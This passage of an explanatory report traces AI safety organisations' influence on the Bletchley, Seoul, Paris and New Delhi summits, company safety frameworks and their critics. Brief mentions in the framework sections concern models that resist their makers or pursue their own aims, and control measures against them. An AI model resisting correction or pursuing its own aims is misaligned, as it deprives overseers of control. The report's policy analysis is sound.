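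The request that companies publish their safety policies has a similar history. In July 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held a small workshop on what the summit should achieve. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, sorted the participants' ideas into six groups. One was to get AI companies to make promises that commercial pressure would otherwise discourage, such as adopting responsible policies on scaling or pausing development after certain test results. Another was for Britain to promote its own policies, including guidance for companies on responsible practices.

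In September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, the same day as the UK government's paper, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection, a smaller American developer, was a late addition.

The result closely resembles what GovAI's workshop had proposed, but the government was not involved in the workshop, and the idea had other sources. Six of the nine areas came from promises that many leading companies had made in July, and some companies had begun publishing policies on scaling in September. GovAI's clearest achievement was to describe a realistic outcome three months early, when the government had announced only a rough plan for the summit.

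In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, fifteen researchers scored the companies' policies against the government's 42 practices, giving two points where a company met a practice, one where it might have met it and none where it failed. Anthropic scored well above the others. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were about level, followed by Amazon and then Meta. The scores measured how well the companies had answered the government's questions, so a company could score highly even if the government's list left out something important.

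MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by Nate Soares, calls most of the requests fine but notes the lack of independent risk assessments. Soares wanted a panel of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, to judge how dangerous each company was. He also wanted governments to plan for what to do if tests show that a company cannot safely continue and smaller groups are close behind it. He gave all the companies he reviewed an F, though he rated some much higher than others within that grade.

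Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely for the same article, found them hard to compare. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offered $20,000, and he wasn't sure the difference meant anything. Other differences were clearer: Google DeepMind discussed the danger that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, while Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes of any kind. This is a good argument for publishing even weak policies, because outsiders could now see what each company had left out. The practice also spread, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies.

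### The declaration and the promises to continue

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. ControlAI criticised the declaration for not mentioning extinction. The declaration also calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", although its plans for joint work are about frontier AI.

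China's signature was perhaps the hardest to get. Several participants in GovAI's workshop had argued that the summit might be the only chance to include China, because bodies such as the G7 left it out. One disagreed, thinking China's presence would make the talks less productive. Sunak invited China, and a Chinese vice-minister spoke on AI safety at the same event as the American commerce secretary.

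South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next one in person. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead a scientific report on frontier AI, with advisers from the participating countries. Participants left more ambitious ideas for later meetings. Several suggested that voluntary promises would eventually need legal backing, and some suggested that companies might have to prove certain models safe before releasing them.

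Most verdicts were favourable. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the results to be at the upper end of what would have seemed plausible two weeks earlier, although he found Sunak's deferential public interview with Elon Musk strange and suspected that British influence over AI had already peaked. Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at GovAI called the meeting "largely a success" in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*.

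By then there had been some progress on nearly everything on GovAI's list. This is weaker evidence of GovAI's influence than it seems, because most summits produce a joint statement and a plan to meet again, and hosts don't need a think tank to suggest either.

### The critics' case

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, which represents 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, although both had places at the summit.

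The signatories objected that the summit focused on speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Meanwhile, they wrote, algorithms were getting workers fired, lenders were profiling people by postcode, and the police were using discredited methods to predict crime. They also objected that the people most exposed to such harms had hardly any part in the event.

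Rights groups made similar complaints separately. Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned the government against being led by "speculative discourses". ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called the guest list "far from inclusive" and pointed to the growing use of AI for surveillance in Britain, which was awkward for a government offering to lead the world on safety. The Open Rights Group's Abby Burke added that automated decisions by British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias on a massive scale.

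The Ada Lovelace Institute saw the underlying question as "safety for whom, and from what?" Deepfake pornography mostly harms women, for example, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in poorer countries. Even well-meaning attendees could easily rank these problems too low if the people affected were not at the meeting.

Marsh made a related argument about power in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Marsh argued that worries about catastrophe already had rich backers and made good newspaper stories, so a government could do more good by giving its attention to people who had neither. Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the European Union in a year with about €2 million from one of the main funds for European civil society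 groups working on AI. But this compares a whole industry's lobbying, on every subject, with a single fund. It also offers little evidence about AI safety organisations, whose money came mostly from philanthropists.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and thought the summit a very good idea, but he also made the best historical case for the critics. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a catastrophic attack that never came. They paid less attention to ordinary software flaws, which allowed data theft and disruption on an industrial scale. Martin feared that talk of extinction could divert effort in the same way.

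Martin found a polite but fundamental disagreement among the delegates. Some feared human extinction, while others, notably Meta, thought the dangers fairly small. He belonged to a middle group that saw several separate problems, each manageable with its own remedy. He thought disruption to jobs and the control of military AI need such different responses that there is no single thing called AI safety.

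### The statement from inside and the fringe

Seven organisations and five individuals at the summit also protested, publishing a joint statement on 1 November, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and give regulators the power to punish companies. They also noted that the UK government had invited only a small subset of the civil society groups working on AI, so they could not speak for everyone the technology affects.

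CLTR signed the statement alongside the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. It was the only one of the six safety organisations to sign, but the statement was consistent with its programme, which also called for outside checks and enforceable rules. The signatories insisted that companies must not "mark their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase to argue for a government testing team, but he and the signatories disagreed over whether to turn the principle into law.

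People without an invitation could go to other events that week. The groups behind the open letter spoke at the AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October. The AI Fringe, a larger series of talks in London and elsewhere, covered subjects from the future of work to climate change. CLTR staff took part and reported more agreement than disagreement about the risks. Many discussions seemed to complement those at Bletchley Park, although some people saw the programme as opposition to the summit. There was also confusion over what the government meant by frontier AI, and some people claimed that technology companies had pushed for the summit's narrow focus to control the debate about regulation.

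### The reply

The organisers said they had consulted widely even though they could invite few people. The UK government counted 24 events before the summit and named six partners: two national academies, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK, a network for entrepreneurs and the national standards body. Participants raised bias, deepfakes and lost jobs, and some asked for a single assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risks. Bengio's report, announced days later, was close to this request, though the government may already have been planning it when it wrote the summary. None of the six partners represents workers or campaigns for human rights, so the consultation addressed only part of the complaint.

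Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce said the summit had deliberately focused on the most capable models because greater capability can bring greater risk. Donelan argued that no one had done in-depth international work solely on frontier AI. Marsh replied that many well-funded organisations were doing that, which was true of non-profits but much less true of governments. The organisers also said that working on frontier risks did not rule out working on present harms, and one of the eight round tables was about society.

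CLTR also thought both kinds of risk mattered. It asked the British government to draw on more of civil society before the next summit, and it didn't defend the guest list.

In *After the Summit* (2023), the technology policy consultant Ben Hawes and the computer scientist Wendy Hall treated the two complaints separately, which seems right. They could not see that cooperation on long-term risks had materially held back work on better-known ones. Events that autumn support their view. President Biden signed an executive order covering civil rights and workers two days before the summit, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The British government was not planning an AI law for either kind of risk, so the summit did not replace one, though it must have taken up a good deal of ministers' time.

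They found the complaint about missing groups harder to dismiss, and the guest list supports it. The government invited 40 industry bodies and could have made room for a trade union.

### How separate the two research communities are

The quarrel between organisations at Bletchley Park had a counterpart in research. To measure that divide, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard papers about other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

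Papers that used only safety terms counted as safety papers, those that used only ethics terms counted as ethics papers, and the rest counted as mixed. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. About 83% of the links joined two people in the same field, compared with about half expected by chance in a network of two similar-sized groups. This separation also makes it harder to reach researchers in the other field through mutual colleagues. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could be connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

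Other numbers in the paper make the divide look less stark. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own field. Those figures produce the overall 83% exactly if every link joins two people who are each classed as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller probably left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one side. The 83% therefore describes the specialists well, but many authors fall in between. The 51% may overstate how many do, since a single term from the other field is enough to make an author mixed.

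Roytburg and Miller also stress how much depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration seems to come from a few people writing with many others, as is normal in research networks, and only a little from the split between the fields.

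The study covers conference papers but leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. It also cannot show who reads whom, or whether campaigners are as divided as researchers. Roytburg and Miller think two disagreements keep the fields apart. One is the familiar charge that talk of extinction is a distraction, and the other is a complaint from the engineering side that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system. But they conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They propose conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, and shared tests in which a model must both resist attempts to get round its safeguards and treat different groups fairly.

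## 2024: the Seoul summit and the company commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would explain how they would recognise a dangerous model and what they would do about it. The idea came from ARC Evals, a small non-profit evaluator now called METR, and reached a meeting of world leaders within eight months of the group first describing it publicly. The first company to adopt the idea credited ARC Evals, which makes its origin easier to trace than that of most ideas from AI safety organisations.

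### From ARC Evals to Anthropic

ARC Evals, later renamed METR, tested models for dangerous abilities, but such tests are of little use unless somebody has decided what happens when a model fails. The group's solution was the "responsible scaling policy", where scaling means training ever more powerful models. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group explained that a company should state which abilities it can handle safely with its present precautions, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling models until those precautions improve. For example, a company might decide not to release a model able to help someone build a biological weapon until its filters reliably block such requests.

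ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was keeping its commitments, and it warned against rushed or opaque policy changes.

Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals posted its explanation. It credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also names Paul Christiano. Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the Bletchley Park summit, the company singled out its promise to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its precautions.

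People in AI safety disagreed about whether this was progress. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a LessWrong index page by elifland (2023), lists one essay calling the policies "pauses done right" and another calling them "Risk Management Done Wrong". The second was by Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a research non-profit that later graded the companies' policies. In spring 2023, FLI had asked companies to stop at once. A scaling policy let them continue until their own test results required them to stop, so it was much easier to accept and to bend.

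The British government then included "responsible capability scaling" in its October 2023 paper on company safety, and OpenAI adopted a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, before the end of the year. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that companies already had.

### The meeting in Seoul

The Seoul summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley Park. PauseAI held protests in several countries beforehand. On 21 May President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders, and ministers met in person the next day. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, whose text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign.

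The company promises got most of the attention. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* printed praise from company executives and from Beth Barnes of METR, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, appeared in it as an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI.

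Most of them saw the promises as a first step. Barnes wanted international agreement on "red lines" that developers must not cross without adequate precautions. Garfinkel expected the promises to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Hendrycks thought they would help lay the foundation for national regulation, and Yoshua Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The ministers got endorsements from several of the people best placed to criticise a weak agreement.

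### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered parts, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nearly every part leaves an important decision to the company.

| Part | What a signatory promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which tests to run, and whether outsiders run any |
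| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks below them | Which precautions to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all | Whether its precautions are good enough to continue |
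| V | To keep improving its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI | To assign responsibilities and sufficient resources | Whether anyone can overrule the chief executive |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out the promises | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its models and its framework | Whether to involve them |

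The strongest commitment is in part IV, where a company promises to abandon a model that it can't make safe. But the company itself sets the risk threshold, runs the tests and judges the precautions. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a smaller company can reasonably argue that it has nothing to report. No government took responsibility for checking compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) later proposed giving the summits a permanent secretariat to follow up with the companies.

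The companies did accept a deadline, however. Each had to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The original sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

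### Who published a framework

When the deadline arrived, the Midas Project, a small American non-profit watchdog, published an online report card. It found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments (The Midas Project, 2025). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, cited the report card in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

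METR keeps the simplest count, listing frameworks without grading them, and says that a listing is not an endorsement. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that did not meet the commitment, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are counted as failures. The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

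The total seems to have changed little since. As of 3 June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Some of the companies that failed to keep the commitments had been enthusiastic about them. At Seoul, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris, although Microsoft had by then hired most of Inflection's staff. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of the "crucial responsibility" of ensuring safety. In October 2025, when Zhipu still hadn't published a framework, he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. No other company head in FLI's index had signed it.

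Six of the signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, at the time of the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six published the safety framework they had promised, but only six of the other 14 signatories did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar split in how well companies kept earlier promises to the American government. The same six companies scored highest, each with at least 66%, and companies that signed later generally did worse. The forum may have helped its members, since it publishes advice on how to comply. But they are also large, closely watched companies with policy staff, so they would probably have scored well anyway.

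### What the frameworks leave out

SaferAI has examined the companies' frameworks most closely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Promises that a company "will" do something score higher than statements that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored three of the four main areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific ones.

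The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of what each company lacks is already in place at a competitor.

Stelling and colleagues found almost no plans for discovering kinds of danger that nobody has yet thought of. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Plans for keeping control of a model that resists its makers mostly described research still to be done. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero.

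The low scores partly reflect the criteria used. Two years earlier, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had found that Anthropic, the best-scoring company, met 82% of the practices on the British government's list. Anthropic's score in 2025 was less than half that, but its care had not declined to the same extent. The British list was based on what companies were already doing or had promised, while SaferAI drew on industries that had decades of experience with accidents. SaferAI's criteria also come from a paper on which Campos was lead author, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

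Another limit of reading documents is that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, yet it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. An earlier draft of the framework included specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, left those thresholds out.

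FLI's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, FLI staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers. They also sent each company a survey, and five responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and FLI averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

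This table shows both sets of framework grades. FLI grades fewer companies, and SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy in force before February 2026.

| Signatory | Signed | Framework | SaferAI score (2025) | FLI grade for framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Published | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Published | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | May 2024 | Published | 24% | – |
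| Meta | May 2024 | Published | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Published | 20% | C |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Published | 18% | – |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Published | 18% | – |
| NVIDIA | Later | Published | 16% | – |
| xAI | May 2024 | Published | 16% | D |
| Magic | Later | Published | 11% | – |
| Naver | May 2024 | Published | 10% | – |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Published | 8% | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | May 2024 | None | – | D- |
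| Mistral | May 2024 | None | – | F |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | – | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | Later | None | – | – |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Related documents only | – | – |

The most serious finding by FLI's reviewers in 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's original policy had committed it to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, it would only consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

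METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and then five in 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. Such frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to the policy, though it isn't bad in itself, since Anthropic had said from the start that it would need to correct its course.

At Seoul, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. By mid-2026 both had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. There is a reasonable argument for this condition, since careless companies would take the lead if a careful one stopped alone. But the Seoul promise made no exception for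 what competitors might do.

The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials on its current flagship model to measure how much it would help people do serious harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Its leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisers.

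FLI is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its worries. Two of the 37 headings reward companies for answering FLI's survey and for endorsing the 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI organised. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to adapt, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not the missing framework.

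SaferAI and FLI agree that the frameworks' main weaknesses are vague thresholds, little outside checking, and no clear statement of who can stop a release. FLI's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's headings and some of its evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two studies were independent.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is harsher, arguing that companies abandon their promises whenever these conflict with releasing a product. Its main example is GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this rating required OpenAI to have protections against the model pursuing its own aims, and that OpenAI did not meet this requirement.

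### The AI safety institutes

Governments also set up bodies to do some of the testing themselves. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the American was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Japan and Singapore had institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, and South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024. The European Union gave similar work to its AI Office.

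Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, named AI safety institutes as one of the summit's four main themes. The leaders had agreed a declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science, and that November an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, although some had no institute yet.

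Several of the senior staff came from AI safety organisations, including Christiano at the American institute and GovAI's Jade Leung at the British one. FLI also lists David Krueger as a founding research director in Britain. There seems to be no published count of other employees from such organisations. Many came from elsewhere. For example, Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

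The institutes had expertise but no legal power to make developers hand over their models. At Bletchley Park, four large developers had agreed to let the British institute test their systems before release. Six months later, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also assesses foreign AI systems and is supposed to defend American companies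 against burdensome foreign rules. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December.

The safety organisations lost less from these changes than the ethics groups did. Catastrophic misuse stayed on the agenda because it is also a security problem that defence ministries understand, while bias had no security rationale to keep it there.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park gave researchers another way to reach governments. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers agreed to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

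Bengio chairs the project. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has 34 writers, including him. Fifteen work at universities. Four come from SaferAI, GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Concordia AI, and others come from related groups such as Apollo Research and Epoch AI. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter, also co-wrote the study that gave the companies low marks.

The writers have full control of the text, but subject experts comment on early drafts. A later draft goes for comment to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The countries named on that panel include China but not the United States. The British institute and Mila, Bengio's research centre, provide the secretariat.

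Thirty civil society bodies reviewed the 2026 edition. The grouping below is approximate because the Institute for Law & AI and The Future Society also work on issues other than severe risks.

| Kind of body | Reviewers of the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| AI safety organisations (7) | AI Safety Asia, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Good Ancestors Policy, Institute for Law & AI, SaferAI, The Future Society |
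| AI ethics and digital-rights groups (4) | Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithm Audit, Digital Futures Lab, Mozilla Foundation |
| Research, professional and other bodies (19) | African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Forum New Zealand, Alan Turing Institute, Carnegie Endowment, Certa Foundation's Center for Law and Innovation, EON Institute, Equiano Institute, Ethics Centre, Gradient Institute, HumAIne Foundation, Interface, Israel Democracy Institute, Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation, NASSCOM, Old Ways New, RAND, Royal Society, Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Policies Association |

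Eighteen companies and other industry bodies also sent comments. There were no trade unions, as at Bletchley Park, and no campaign groups such as ControlAI or PauseAI. The informal reviewers include Hendrycks and Garfinkel, but the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, and Marietje Schaake, who had complained about the agenda at Bletchley Park. Either adviser would have objected to a draft that seemed far-fetched to them.

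The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so its influence comes mainly from which risks it covers and what it calls them. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, said the change followed extensive consultation and would complement other work, including a new United Nations scientific panel. The change also brought the report closer to what safety organisations had always wanted to discuss.

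Their vocabulary appears in the foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the next summit. He picks out dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to prevent severe failures. Both are central to the policy that ARC Evals had described less than three years earlier. Another of the project's publications assessed the results less favourably. According to the Australian Government's summary, *Second key update*, it found that 12 companies had frameworks, but that practice was mixed and hard for outsiders to verify.

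### A basis for law or a substitute for it

Hendrycks's prediction that the promises would prepare the way for regulation was at least partly right. Developers of the most powerful models can show they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California went further in one respect by setting fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own framework. Other American states have since passed similar laws.

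Legislators could require a document that leading companies already produced. This weakened the usual objection that a rule is impractical, because the companies had said at Seoul that they could produce one. The requirement also covered some companies that had ignored the Seoul promise. Mistral, for example, published no framework after Seoul, but it has signed the European code and so must give one to the AI Office. FLI noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that legal deadlines were more effective than a summit.

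The argument against voluntary promises is that they let governments look busy while putting off legislation. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would make such commitments mandatory, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Britain had a testing institute and a set of company promises, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it still had no law on frontier AI development in 2025. The government elected in 2024 had promised one. The companies, including those that did not keep their promises, got credit for making them.

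It is hard to show that the companies' voluntary promises delayed legislation. The British government had decided against new legislation in March 2023, before any company had a scaling policy. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act five months before Seoul, and the promises did not stop California from legislating. The argument that they did cause delay is most convincing in Britain after the 2024 election, when ministers who said they wanted a law could point to arrangements that seemed to be working.

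Events in 2026 strengthened a different objection, that voluntary promises are least reliable when they matter most. Companies loosened their pledges to pause in the same months that they built models they thought too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. When the American government wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market that June, it used export controls, which were not part of the Seoul commitments.

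The laws also share some of the promises' weaknesses. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a good reason to keep the wording vague, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The European code gives officials a firmer basis for judging frameworks because it sets criteria they must meet. But companies still set their own thresholds, as they did after Seoul.

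## 2025 to early 2026: the agenda widens at the Paris and New Delhi summits

Only the first of the four summits had the word "safety" in its official name. The Seoul summit still covered safety but added innovation and inclusion, and the next two hosts moved further away from safety. France used the Paris summit in February 2025 to attract investors and promote AI in the public interest. A year later, India used the New Delhi summit to attract more investors and discuss what AI could do for poorer countries. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

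### Why the subject changed

Each host set an agenda that suited it. Britain wanted to lead the world on AI safety and had set up a testing team. France had Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large AI models, and plenty of nuclear power for data centres. India had a huge technology workforce and digital public services it was proud of. Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in the safety of advanced AI.

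Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 also mattered, though less than it might seem, because France had already chosen the Paris summit's five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the meeting as defined by the turbulence of Trump's first hundred days, with its "deregulatory fever" and hostility to talk of safety. That description fits the mood in Paris.

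Many governments also wanted the agenda to change. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the shift to a widespread desire to benefit from AI and a fear that cost, regulation or unsuitable products would prevent this. A country without a frontier AI company has little to contribute to a meeting about testing frontier models, and much more to gain from one about investment, farming or software in its own languages.

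Both summits also brought large investment announcements. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI around the Paris summit. In New Delhi, the Indian government announced more than $250 billion of infrastructure pledges, and the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. The largest pledges run for longer than that. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Even so, a host can show voters such figures more easily than a safety framework.

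### Paris: the consultation and the side events

In autumn 2024 The Future Society and several French partners, including the online platform Make.org, helped run a public consultation for the French organisers. More than 10,000 citizens and about 200 experts and organisations took part. The consultation gave an AI safety organisation an official role in preparing the summit, but France had already chosen the themes, so participants could mainly comment on how to pursue them.

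France also brought outsiders into a steering committee and working groups. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge that the working groups had "variable impact" and say that access to the main summit was restricted. They know well how such committees work, but they also have a stake in wider participation because they work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and human-rights groups, and for a research centre at a law university in Delhi.

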